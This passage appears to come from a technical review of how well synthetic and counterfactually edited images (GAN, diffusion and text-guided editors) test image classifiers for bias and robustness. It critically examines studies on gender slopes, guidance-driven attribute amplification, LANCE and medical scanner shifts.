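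The reply works well for robustness tests, which check whether a classifier's output stays stable when the image changes. But it leaves open whether a system treats women and men differently, which many auditors care about. Joo and Kärkkäinen tried to answer that question in *Gender Slopes* (2020) for image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They collected photographs of people in 129 occupations and used a modified Fader Network to make each face more feminine or more masculine in seven steps. They held other attributes such as smiling and age fixed, and pasted only the facial skin back into the photograph, so hair, clothes and background stayed the same.

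For each step, they counted how often a service returned a label such as "nurse" and divided by the count for the gender-neutral face. They then fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means the label was more common on feminine faces. The last column below shows each slope as a ratio between the label's frequencies on typical feminine and masculine faces, assuming that the line passes through the neutral face.

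| Service | Label | Slope | More common on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Secretary | −0.273 | Feminine faces | 1.75 |
| Google | Nurse | −0.073 | Feminine faces | 1.16 |
| Amazon | Nurse | −0.031 | Feminine faces | 1.06 |
| Amazon | Attorney | 0.113 | Masculine faces | 1.25 |
| IBM | Scientist | 0.254 | Masculine faces | 1.68 |
| Clarifai | Film director | 0.342 | Masculine faces | 2.04 |

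Joo and Kärkkäinen suspect that the services learned these associations from pictures on the web. In their own image searches, 86% of the nurses were women. They couldn't confirm their suspicion because they didn't have access to the services' training data.

The design rules out some rival explanations. All seven versions of a face come from the editor, so blur or a visible seam that is equally strong in all of them can't produce a slope. Neither can hair or background, which don't change. But make-up and beard shadow are part of the facial skin and may change with the gender setting, so the services may be reacting to lipstick rather than the shape of the face. Whether that is a rival explanation or part of the gender effect depends on what one means by gender. Pasting in the faces can also produce odd combinations, such as a masculine face with a woman's hair and clothes, so the slopes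 may differ from the effect of changing the whole person. The paper lists only labels with clear slopes, so the table doesn't show how a typical label behaves.

They also concluded that the services were less sensitive to race than to gender. That may be true, but they used only five steps for race, so if they calculated significance from the same averages as the slope, a label needed a correlation of about 0.99 for race and 0.95 for gender to pass their threshold. The race edits may also have been weaker.

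Balakrishnan and colleagues avoid part of the critics' objection by defining gender as what onlookers perceive, on a five-point scale, rather than as a person's identity. This lets them measure whether an edit worked, but it doesn't settle which features the edit should change. One editing model could make a face look like a woman's by changing the jaw and another by adding make-up, and the same classifier might react to only one of these changes. Their regression raises the same issue because it controls for hair length, make-up and facial hair. Its coefficient for gender therefore measures only the association that remains when these visible signs of gender are held fixed. Whether that is the right quantity depends on whether one sees make-up as separate from gender or as a way people show it.

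Editing visible features one at a time can miss a classifier's reactions to combinations of features. In the transects, the difference in errors between male and female faces was fairly constant among adults up to middle age, but different for children, teenagers and older people. A test that changed gendered features only on young adults would have missed this variation with age.

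## Do text-guided and diffusion editors give more reliable tests?

Most of the face audits relied on GANs that could change only a short list of attributes in portraits. Diffusion models handle many more kinds of scene, usually with more realistic results, and testers can use text prompts to request changes that nobody has labelled, such as a different breed of dog in front of a sled. The tests are therefore broader, but not necessarily more reliable, because a realistic image can still be the wrong edit and a short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified.

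### From photograph to noise and back

A diffusion model learns from photographs that contain varying amounts of noise. At step t, the noisy version of a photograph x₀ is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and α_t falls from 1 at step 0 to almost 0 at the last step, for instance step 1,000. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy image, the step number and a list of attributes c. Its prediction, ε_pred, gives an estimate of the clean image, and from there one can move to a neighbouring step s:

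x_clean = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_pred) / √α_t

x_s = √α_s · x_clean + √(1 − α_s) · ε_pred

With s = t − 1, this removes a little noise. With s = t + 1, it adds a little. Neither direction involves chance, so a photograph always leads to the same noise. Xia and colleagues use this to edit real images in the three steps of a structural causal model:

1. Start from the photograph and add noise step by step, giving the network the photograph's true attributes.
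2. Change the target attribute and any others that it causes.
3. Start from the resulting noise and remove it step by step, giving the network the new attributes.

The noise from step 1 represents U, the circumstances that should stay the same. It still contains traces of the photograph's layout, so the edited image resembles the original. If the network predicted noise perfectly, editing without changing any attribute would return the original exactly.

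### Why stronger guidance disturbs the rest of the picture

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, explain that diffusion models tend to ignore the attribute list, because noise weakens the link between attributes and image during training. The usual remedy is guidance, in which a weight ω exaggerates the difference between the noise prediction with the list, ε(c), and the one with a blank in its place, ε(∅). The network can make both predictions because training sometimes leaves the list blank. Guidance amounts to drawing images from a distribution proportional to

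p(x) · p(c | x)^ω

where p(c | x) measures how strongly an image suggests the attributes in c. Suppose a tester adds glasses to a smiling face, so that c contains both "glasses" and "smiling". If the two attributes are independent given the image, p(c | x) is a product with one factor for each, and the exponent ω applies to both. Take two possible results with equally clear glasses, one with a faint smile that suggests "smiling" with probability 0.6 and one with a broad smile that suggests it with probability 0.9. Without guidance, this factor favours the broad smile by 1.5 to 1. With ω = 3, it favours it by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. The tester asked for glasses and is likely to get a broader smile as well. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

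Guidance also prevents the edit from retracing its steps, even if no attribute changes, because the first step adds noise without guidance and the third removes it with guidance. Rasal and colleagues measured this mismatch on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of part of CelebA, using eyeglasses as one of the edited attributes. They tested a plain diffusion editor and a version with an added encoder, which summarizes the photograph in a latent code. The code stays fixed while the model removes the noise, and it helps preserve the person's identity.

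| Editor | Guidance weight | Correct glasses (F1 score) | Error of the null edit | Visual change caused by the glasses edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 94.1 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
| Plain | 2 | 99.1 | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| Plain | 3 | 99.3 | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| With latent code | None | 93.3 | 0.007 | 0.077 |
| With latent code | 2 | 96.9 | 0.130 | 0.096 |
| With latent code | 3 | 97.7 | 0.174 | 0.107 |

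The F1 score combines missed and false detections by an attribute predictor, and 100 is perfect. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 in the plain editor improves the F1 score for glasses by only 0.2 points but makes the null edit, in which nothing should change, about 50% worse. A smile classifier may react to these unintended changes, so choosing the weight that gives the clearest glasses can make the test less accurate.

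The latent code reduces the visual change at every weight. That's probably an improvement, but the glasses also become slightly less recognizable, and fainter glasses would reduce the change anyway. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an older diffusion editor came closest to restoring the original image when researchers reversed its edits, but it had produced the requested digit only 17% of the time, so there was often little to reverse.

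Rasal and colleagues also adjust the blank condition at every step, which pulls the guided path back towards the path from the photograph to noise. In their examples, this better preserves backgrounds, hairstyles and skin tone. The adjustment takes about three minutes per image, and they tuned its strength separately for each example, which would be hard to do for thousands of test images.

Even with these additions, the editor needed more labels, because in early trials changing a smile sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues gave the model labels for gender, lipstick, baldness and hats, and kept these fixed during the edit. Like a label for the occasion of a portrait, these labels help only with features that somebody has thought to label.

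### Separate weights for what changes and what stays

Xia and colleagues' method, *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, divides the labelled attributes into two groups. One contains the target attribute and everything it causes, and the other contains the attributes that should stay the same. Each group gets its own weight:

ε = ε(∅) + ω₁ · [ε(c_change) − ε(∅)] + ω₂ · [ε(c_keep) − ε(∅)]

The network makes a prediction for each group with the other group's labels blanked out. This needs three predictions per step instead of two, but no new training objective. On CelebA-HQ, the attributes were smiling, gender and youth. The table shows the change in an attribute predictor's AUC compared with unguided edits. The single weight was 3, and the separate weights were 3 for the edited attribute and 1.2 for the others.

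| Edited attribute | Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Single weight | +12.3 | +3.0 | +11.7 |
| Smiling | Separate weights | +13.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Male | Single weight | +11.6 | +7.4 | +10.4 |
| Male | Separate weights | +0.8 | +7.9 | −3.9 |
| Young | Single weight | +11.0 | +4.2 | +15.4 |
| Young | Separate weights | −0.8 | −5.7 | +25.3 |

With a single weight, editing gender made smiles 11.6 points easier to recognize and gender only 7.4 points easier, though smile recognition had more room to improve. Separate weights almost eliminated the increase for smiles.

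But they still change other attributes. When the edit changed age, the AUC for gender fell from 95.7 to 90.0. For a robustness test, this fall is also an error, because the person's gender has become harder to recognize, although Xia and colleagues treat a lower AUC for untouched attributes as better when they compare methods. A higher second weight would counteract the fall, but if the weight is too high, the amplification returns. Xia and colleagues choose the weights by experiment.

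Strong guidance may also exaggerate the target attribute. The predictor's AUC for youth was 82.8 on real faces but 87.6 on faces with edited ages. The two sets contain different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the edited faces look more typically young or old than real ones. Testing a classifier on them could overstate how strongly it reacts to ordinary differences in age.

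Mammograms show how amplification can mislead a tester about what a classifier responds to. Technicians sometimes put small markers on the skin before taking the image, and Rasal and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers can learn to associate these markers with cancer. When Xia and colleagues edited breast density with a single weight, one example gained extra circular markers. If a cancer classifier reacted to those markers, the tester would wrongly attribute its response to breast density. With separate weights, the markers did not change.

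Rasal and colleagues edited the markers directly while keeping the labels for density and cancer fixed. They removed about 95% of the triangular markers and 92% of the circular ones. Such edits could test whether a cancer classifier relies on the markers, although the test would miss some failures because 5% to 8% of the markers remain.

Amplification also occurs in models other than diffusion models. When Xia and colleagues edited patients' sex in chest X-rays with the 2023 hierarchical autoencoder, the average AUC for the other attributes rose by 9.0 points. They think this comes from the second round of training, which uses attribute predictors to reward clear attributes.

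### Text prompts and the search for failures

Using separate weights requires listing the attributes and deciding which ones should change. A prompt such as "a face with eyeglasses" doesn't include this information, so the editor fills in the rest from associations in its training data. Rasal and colleagues warn that even a small edit can therefore have unintended effects.

An influential early system, *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), replaced labels with text but still used a GAN to generate the images. It combined StyleGAN2 with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that represents both as vectors in the same space. To find the direction for glasses, the system subtracted CLIP's vector for "a face" from its vector for "a face with Eyeglasses" and translated the difference into changes to StyleGAN2's internal settings. A tester can add another attribute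 by typing its name.

For each generated face, the system then searches for the edit strength that most damages the classifier's prediction. The sensitivity score is the average absolute change in the classifier's output at these worst-case strengths. The search penalizes, but does not discard, images whose structure differs from the original or whose correct class has changed according to CLIP.

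To check their system, Luo and colleagues planted known biases in classifiers. They trained one age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without bangs, and only 100 people for each of the other two combinations. The system correctly ranked bangs as the most influential attribute. Bangs also came first when they repeated the test with AttGAN as the editor, but the other attributes had smaller scores. Luo and colleagues think this is because AttGAN separates attributes better. If so, part of the sensitivity to other attributes measured with StyleGAN2 came from leakage between attributes.

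The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the scores. Flip rates depended heavily on the search:

- With five attributes to combine, the system flipped an ordinary age classifier's prediction on 62% of faces. After Luo and colleagues added beards, smiles and lipstick to the list, it flipped 91%.
- In another experiment, one search algorithm flipped the age classifier on 67% of faces and another on 50%. The more successful algorithm's images were less similar to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.57 compared with 0.81, where 1 means identical.

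They also asked 34 people whether edited images still belonged to the original class. For faces, 91% to 94% of the answers were yes, and for cats and dogs, 88% to 90%. A few invalid edits can't explain a flip rate of 91%, but they matter more for a robust classifier. After Luo and colleagues trained the age classifier on edited images, it kept its prediction on 96% of new ones. If 6% to 9% of those faces had changed class, as the answers suggest, the classifier must have wrongly kept its prediction on some of them, and these mistakes would count as robustness.

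Some of the same researchers removed the need for a list of attributes in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Their method searches for a few edits that fool the classifier on many images and only then tries to name what changed. GPT-4, a large language model, supplies candidate names, and CLIP ranks them by how well they match the difference between the original and edited images.

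This system also found planted biases. It identified smiling as the main influence on one gender classifier and lipstick as the main influence on an eyeglasses classifier. For an age classifier with a planted bias towards bangs, it ranked brown hair first and bangs second. Wang and colleagues argue that brown hair is a real bias too, because 86% of CelebA faces with brown hair are labelled "young". That figure would be more persuasive if it were compared with the share of faces with other hair colours that are labelled "young".

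They tested a cat-and-dog classifier with both StyleGAN and a diffusion model. Out of 88 candidate attributes, the same six ranked highest with both editors, including green eyes, vertical pupils and pointed ears. But this agreement is weak evidence against errors the editors share, and the same copy of CLIP constrained and interpreted both sets of edits. It's also debatable whether a reaction to vertical pupils is a weakness. Cats have them and dogs don't, so a good classifier may well use them.

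When Wang and colleagues removed the CLIP-based penalty for changing the correct class, the search changed the gender classifier's prediction by changing the person's apparent gender. With the penalty, it removed the person's smile, which was the planted bias. The system can therefore distinguish a classifier's mistake from a correct change of prediction only as well as CLIP can. Wang and colleagues call their use of CLIP a proof of concept, and Luo and colleagues state that they assume CLIP is free of bias.

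### LANCE: a language model chooses the change

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, moved from faces to ordinary photographs. Their system works in four steps:

1. One model writes a caption for the photograph.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium, such as turning a photo into a painting.
3. A diffusion model edits the photograph to match the new caption. It adjusts the blank condition to stay close to the original, as in the method of Rasal and colleagues.
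4. Filters remove captions that change the correct class and images that don't match the requested change.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers tend to rely on the surroundings. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got right. "Reconstructed" images went through the diffusion model with their captions unchanged. For "random words" images, a simpler model replaced one word of the caption.

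| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Random words | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

LANCE lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while reconstruction changed it by at most 0.4. Inversion alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, but errors that occur only when the caption changes might.

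To check for those, 15 people judged 50 edited images. They rated realism at 4.2 out of 5 and found the original class still plausible for 95% of the images. The accuracy drops are small enough for the other 5% to matter, because the test keeps the old labels and so counts a correct change of prediction on those images as an error. Such errors could account for up to about 4.0 points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop and 4.3 points for ConvNeXt, enough to cover its entire 4.2-point drop. The real contribution is probably smaller, because a classifier may still give the old answer for some of those images. Fifty images are too few for a precise estimate, but ConvNeXt's drop could still come largely from invalid images.

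The comparison between types of edit has a similar weakness. The classifiers may well depend on the background, since changing it affected their confidence most. But some of this effect may come from changes to the object itself. People gave background edits the lowest score for making the requested change, 3.3 out of 5, because these edits sometimes altered the wrong part of the image.

Individual examples are often more convincing than the averages. In one photograph, ResNet-50 recognized a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed to recognize it after LANCE changed the huskies to schnauzers. Schnauzers can pull a sled, so this is a real failure even if the editor changed other things too.

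In other examples, the diffusion model changed attributes that the new caption didn't mention. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the model also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. When "people" became "athletes", it changed a person's apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues inspected all 781 edited images for such problems and excluded eight more.

The editors in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. Later ones probably make fewer visible mistakes, but they could just as easily give a lifeguard the wrong gender, and the error would be harder to spot in a more realistic image.

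### Masks and filters

Marking part of an image is one way to specify what should stay fixed. Prabhu and colleagues mention ImageNet-E, a benchmark that uses diffusion models to vary an object's background, size, position and direction, and that needs a mask outlining the object in each image. They consider it too limited because it covers only a few kinds of change and uses the same images for every classifier. Using the same images can be an advantage, though, because a difference between two classifiers' results then can't come from different test images.

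RadEdit uses masks to confine changes to chosen regions of medical images. For example, a mask can protect a chest drain that an unmasked edit might remove along with the pneumothorax.

For glasses, a mask around the eyes would keep the mouth unchanged, which neither a prompt nor a guidance weight can guarantee. But the true counterfactual may include shadows on the cheeks, which a tight mask would leave out. The editor could also change the shape of the eyes inside the mask. Age affects the whole face, hair and neck, so a mask for an age edit would protect little more than the background.

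Filters remove bad edits after they are made. When Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 captions by hand, LANCE's caption filter had a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 98.4%. Its mistakes included accepting a change from "typewriter" to "painting" in a picture whose correct class was "space bar". Judging the edited image is harder, and LANCE uses CLIP for that, which is also one of the four classifiers it tests. CLIP lost the most accuracy of the four, so it doesn't seem to have benefited much, but a filter could favour a classifier that tends to fail on the same images.

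Such a filter can also hide real failures. Suppose an editor makes 1,000 images, of which 100 are faulty, and a classifier fails on 90 of the 900 correct ones. Its true failure rate is 10%, but if every faulty image also counts as a failure, the unfiltered test gives 19%. Now suppose a filter removes 90 of the faulty images, but also 45 of the correct images that the classifier gets wrong, because unusual pictures confuse both models. The test then records 55 failures among 865 images, or 6.4%, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. People who checked the remaining images would find only about 1% faulty and have no reason to suspect that the filter had removed half of the real failures.

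## How well do scores on edited images predict scores on real images?

A tester who has no true counterfactuals can still compare edited images with real ones as groups. For example, a hospital with labelled X-rays from two scanners can edit the first scanner's images to look as if they came from the second. It can then run its classifiers on the edited images and on real images from the second scanner, and check whether performance changes by the same amount on both. The two scanners X-rayed different patients, so the comparison can't show whether any single edit is right. But it measures the combined effect of the editor's errors on the score, including errors that filters and human judges miss.

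### Direction, ranking and size

Edited images can predict the real result in three senses. In an invented example, three classifiers are all 88% accurate on familiar images and lose 5, 6 and 7 points on a new scanner. Three editors predict these changes as follows:

| | A | B | C | Direction | Ranking | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | −5 | −6 | −7 | | | |
| Editor 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | Right | Right | 4 points |
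| Editor 2 | −7 | −6 | −5 | Right | Reversed | 1.3 points |
| Editor 3 | +3 | +2 | +1 | Wrong | Right | 8 points |

To decide whether to investigate further, for example by collecting labelled images from the new scanner, it is enough to predict the direction of the change in accuracy correctly. Choosing between classifiers requires the right ranking, so Editor 3 would be suitable even though its images wrongly show every classifier improving. Relying on Editor 2 would lead to choosing the worst classifier, despite Editor 2 having the smallest error. When a classifier has to meet a fixed standard, the predicted size of the change must be right. If the hospital requires 85% accuracy, classifier A would pass with 87% on Editor 1's images, but its accuracy on real images is 83%.

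For direction, the usual measure is the share of cases in which performance moves the same way on edited and real images. For ranking, Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of results in the two tests:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For size, researchers use the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and the real change. They also often report the Pearson correlation r, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line. It doesn't measure the size of the changes, because the line can have any upward slope and any starting point. Editors 1 and 3 both have a Pearson correlation of 1.

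*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) holds that a synthetic benchmark must at least rank models correctly, but need not reproduce their absolute accuracy. This minimum is sensible for choosing a model, but not for deciding whether a model is good enough to use.

### Edited scans against real scans

Stammel and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence, because they compared edited scans with the kind of real scans the edits were meant to imitate. They used PadChest, which has over 160,000 chest X-rays, and EMBED, which has over 290,000 mammograms. They trained each PadChest classifier to detect pneumonia using scans from only one scanner make (Philips or IDC), only one recorded sex, or only one combination of the two. They trained the EMBED classifiers to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density, using images from a single scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions.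 For each training group, they trained three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) from three random starting points each.

They compared each classifier's performance on familiar images with its performance on edited images and on real images of the other group. The other group's chest X-rays had the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases as the familiar ones, and its mammograms had the same mix of density categories. A deep structural causal model edited the images by changing the scanner, the recorded sex or both. For comparison, they applied five simple changes to the familiar images, each at one fixed strength: gamma correction (which alters the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

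| Shift | Results compared | Right direction | r | τ | Best simple change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 18 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.49 | r = 0.30, τ = 0.13 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 18 | 83% | 0.85 | 0.70 | r ≈ 0.47, τ ≤ 0.36 |
| Both, chest X-rays | 36 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.83 | r = 0.44, τ = 0.43 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 27 | 96% | 0.69 | 0.53 | Weaker than the editor |

The edited images predicted scores on real images better than the simple changes did in every row. Unlike the simple changes, they also correctly predicted that the pneumonia classifiers would do better on IDC images than on the Philips images they were trained on.

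The next table shows the mean absolute errors in average precision for chest X-rays and in AUC for mammograms. Both metrics range from 0 to 1.

| Real images predicted | Editor | Best simple change | Worst simple change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Female | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.086 |
| Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Philips, male | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
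| Philips, female | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| IDC, male | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| IDC, female | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The editor had the smallest error in nine of the eleven rows. Comparing it with the best simple change also puts it at a disadvantage, because a tester wouldn't know in advance which simple change to trust. On the IDC scanner, brightness was the best of the five simple changes for men, with an error of 0.013, but one of the worst for women, with an error of 0.118.

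On the Senograph 2000D, however, the editor was barely better than gamma correction. The simple changes hardly lowered the classifiers' performance and missed the real result by 0.033 to 0.040, so the real drop was probably around 0.04. The editor's error was 0.031, so it seems to have predicted only a small part of that drop. A hospital relying on the edited images would have known that performance would fall on this scanner, but not by how much.

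On the Lorad scanner, all five simple changes did at least as well as the editor. The real change there was probably so small that predicting no change would also have done well.

### Differences between shifts or between classifiers?

Stammel and colleagues trained the editor on images from all the scanners and both sexes, including the groups whose results it was supposed to predict. The training data didn't include the test patients or any diagnoses. The experiment therefore supports using an editor when a hospital has plenty of images from a new scanner but few reliable diagnoses to go with them. It doesn't show that an editor can predict results on a scanner that was missing from its training data. Stammel and colleagues similarly write that the method shifts the data requirements rather than removing them.

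They also pooled results that are not independent, since the same architectures and test patients recur, so they give no significance tests. Pooling makes it hard to tell what the correlations measure. In the scanner experiment, nine of the 18 results are for Philips images and nine for IDC images. If performance falls on one scanner and rises on the other, an editor that reproduces only this difference will have a high correlation, even if scores on its images don't distinguish between the nine classifiers.

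The published τ suggests that this may have happened. The 18 results form 153 pairs, and a τ of 0.49 means that the edited images put 114 pairs in the right order and 39 in the wrong order. In 81 pairs, the two results are for different scanners. On average, real performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, and the edited images gave the right direction for every classifier. If all nine classifiers in each group moved the same way, the edited images ordered all 81 mixed pairs correctly. In that case, all 39 mistakes are among the 72 pairs of classifiers tested on the same scanner, and only 33 of those pairs are in the right order, slightly fewer than the 36 expected by chance.

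This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report a ranking for each scanner. If it is right, the edited images were good for showing which scanner would cause trouble but useless for choosing a classifier for that scanner. The other chest X-ray experiments look better. For recorded sex, at least 49 of the 72 pairs within a group (68%) must have been in the right order. For both attributes together, at least 62% must have been.

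The real scores may be part of the problem. The real Philips set contained only 121 pneumonia cases, and some of the nine classifiers differed only in their random starting point. If their true performance was almost the same, the real ranking was partly due to chance, which no test could have predicted.

The shared starting score could also raise the correlation. Both drops are measured from the same classifier's score on familiar images, so if that score is high by luck, both drops look larger. This can't explain most of the result, though, because drops on the simple changes are measured from the same starting score, and their correlation was only 0.30.

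### Why a wrong edit can predict real scores well

An edit isn't necessarily correct just because its scores match those of real images. The autoencoder that turned snapshots into portraits while adding glasses gave an average smile score of 0.5, exactly the average for real photographs with glasses. A correct editor would leave the average at 0.7, so it would seem to fail when compared with the real photographs. The unintended change to portraits helps predict how the classifier will do on people who wear glasses, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the glasses themselves affect the classifier.

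Stammel and colleagues matched patients by age and diagnosis for chest X-rays, which removes some of these differences between groups. Others probably remain, such as differences in how technicians positioned the patients. Stammel and colleagues therefore treat their edits of recorded sex as a test of everything in the images that varies with sex, including differences in how the images were made.

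The same ambiguity affects photographs. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model with small add-on networks, one for each object class and type of weather, to control how much snow, rain or fog appears. They trained a classifier on photographs from OOD-CV, a dataset that includes real examples of bad weather, and tested it on both generated and real images of bad weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% up to a weather strength of 1.5 and then fell, most of all in fog. Even at the highest strength, 3.0, it was still higher than on the real photographs.

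The generated weather may have been too mild. Dünkel and colleagues think it more likely that the real photographs were harder for other reasons, such as image quality, size and noise. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

Generated images can also exaggerate a problem. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted the diffusion model Stable Diffusion for plates in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of them. But almost all the generated plates were empty, whereas the plates in ImageNet usually hold food. Vendrow and colleagues then taught Stable Diffusion a new "word" for ImageNet's kind of plate by fitting it to the training photographs. With this word in the prompt, the classifier's accuracy was 90% without grass, 75% with grass, and 6% when they requested empty plates.

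To confirm the cause, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The results suggested that the cause was the missing food, not the grass. They took only a few photographs, but controlling what differed between them made the set more informative about the cause than a large collection of photographs of unrelated plates would have been.

### Do synthetic images predict better than ordinary accuracy?

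Classifiers that do well on familiar images tend to do well elsewhere too, so a synthetic test can correlate with real results without adding any information. To be useful, it should predict those results better than ordinary accuracy does. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, made this comparison for 40 networks trained to label every pixel of an image using Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary street photographs. They generated new scenes from Cityscapes' outlines of roads, cars and people, and compared the networks' scores on these scenes with their scores on real photographs taken in bad weather, at night or in India. The table shows the correlations across networks.

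| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Larger version (SDXL) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

For night scenes, scores on the smaller diffusion model's images had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on real images, more than twice the correlation for ordinary Cityscapes scores. In fog, the smaller model's correlation was 0.77, no better than the 0.78 for Cityscapes scores, which require no generated images. The larger model did clearly better in fog, but not at night or in snow.

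The GAN, like the editor in the medical study, was trained on real images of the target conditions. Loiseau and colleagues used only Cityscapes images for the diffusion models' additional training. That comes closer to predicting an unseen shift, but the models' original training probably included many pictures of snow and night scenes.

The correlation can also be good overall but poor for particular objects. With the smaller model's images of India, it was 0.86 for people, 0.00 for vegetation and −0.16 for bicycles. Bicycles were rare in the Indian scenes, so chance may partly explain their low correlation. Still, someone choosing a network to detect cyclists in India could not have relied on the overall figure of 0.71.

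Simple image changes sometimes predict performance in real weather as well as generated scenes do. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared results on common corruptions with results on real driving photographs, also for networks trained on Cityscapes. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, although the artificial snow looks different from real snow. For fog it was only 0.349, and artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. So how realistic a synthetic test looks is a poor guide to how well it predicts real performance.

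Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from an overall correlation of 0.759 that researchers don't need to collect real photographs of such conditions. Their results don't support this for night driving, where brightness changes had a correlation of 0.270. Correlations also depend on factors other than the images. Loiseau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the same general kind of artificial fog and the same real dataset, but they tested their own selection of networks and may have used a different strength of fog.

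### When the ranking changes

Even the newest comparisons give mixed evidence on whether systems rank in the same order on edited and real images. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that detect objects in drone images. In the first test, an image generator added debris to real aerial photographs of roads, and people checked the results and marked the debris by hand. The four systems, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored lower on the 200 edited images than on 76 real ones, but their order was the same. When the researchers resampled the images to account for the small number of photographs, the same system usually came first.

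The second test evaluated four other detectors of vehicles and pedestrians on 446 synthetic images and 1,610 real ones. This time, all four scored higher on the synthetic images. The top-ranked detector was different on the real images, and three of the six pairs of detectors switched order, as many as would in a random ranking on average (τ = 0). Zhi and colleagues didn't calculate the uncertainty for this test, so some of the switches may be between detectors that perform about equally well.

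Zhi and colleagues also found that the synthetic images for this test contained too few small objects and a different mix of classes. This could favour some detectors over others, though they don't claim it caused the reversals. The two tests differed in the task, the systems and the generator, so we can't tell from them which of these differences matters.

Other comparisons fall between these two results. *RealityBench* (2026) reports scores on simulated and real images for 22 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation calculated from ranks.

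| Task | Pearson r | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Read a tape measure | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Name the visible side of a car | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Judge the severity of damage | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For the tape measure, the simulated images may separate very good models from very bad ones but not reliably rank models of similar quality. That would be enough to rule out the weakest candidates, but not to choose between the best two. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), however, models scored lower on synthetic street scenes than on photographs, but their ranking didn't change.

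The strength of an edit can also change how classifiers rank. When Dünkel and colleagues gradually turned photographs into paintings, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low strengths and worse at high ones. An editor that makes all its changes too weak or too strong can therefore change which classifier scores best, even if every image looks right. Testers choosing a classifier for real use need to know roughly how strong the real change will be.

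### Predicting which images will fail

Synthetic results can also help a tester decide which real images to collect. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used datasets for which other researchers had displayed 1,000 photographs on a screen or in print and rephotographed them under many conditions. With these datasets, a tester can compare a digitally damaged image with a real recapture of the same picture.

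Wei and colleagues applied nine kinds of digital damage at two strengths and averaged the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class. They then selected the 20% of correctly classified images with the lowest averages for physical testing. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the failures. These are the shares that different selection rules found under mild recapture conditions, averaged over 44 classifiers:

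| How the tester selects 20% of the images | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Lowest average under natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest average under digital damage | 67% | 45% |

The classifier's confidence on the clean image already gives most of the benefit, and digital damage adds 9 points. Selection got worse when Wei and colleagues swapped the synthetic results between images of the same class, so the results contain information about individual images, not just about which classes are difficult.

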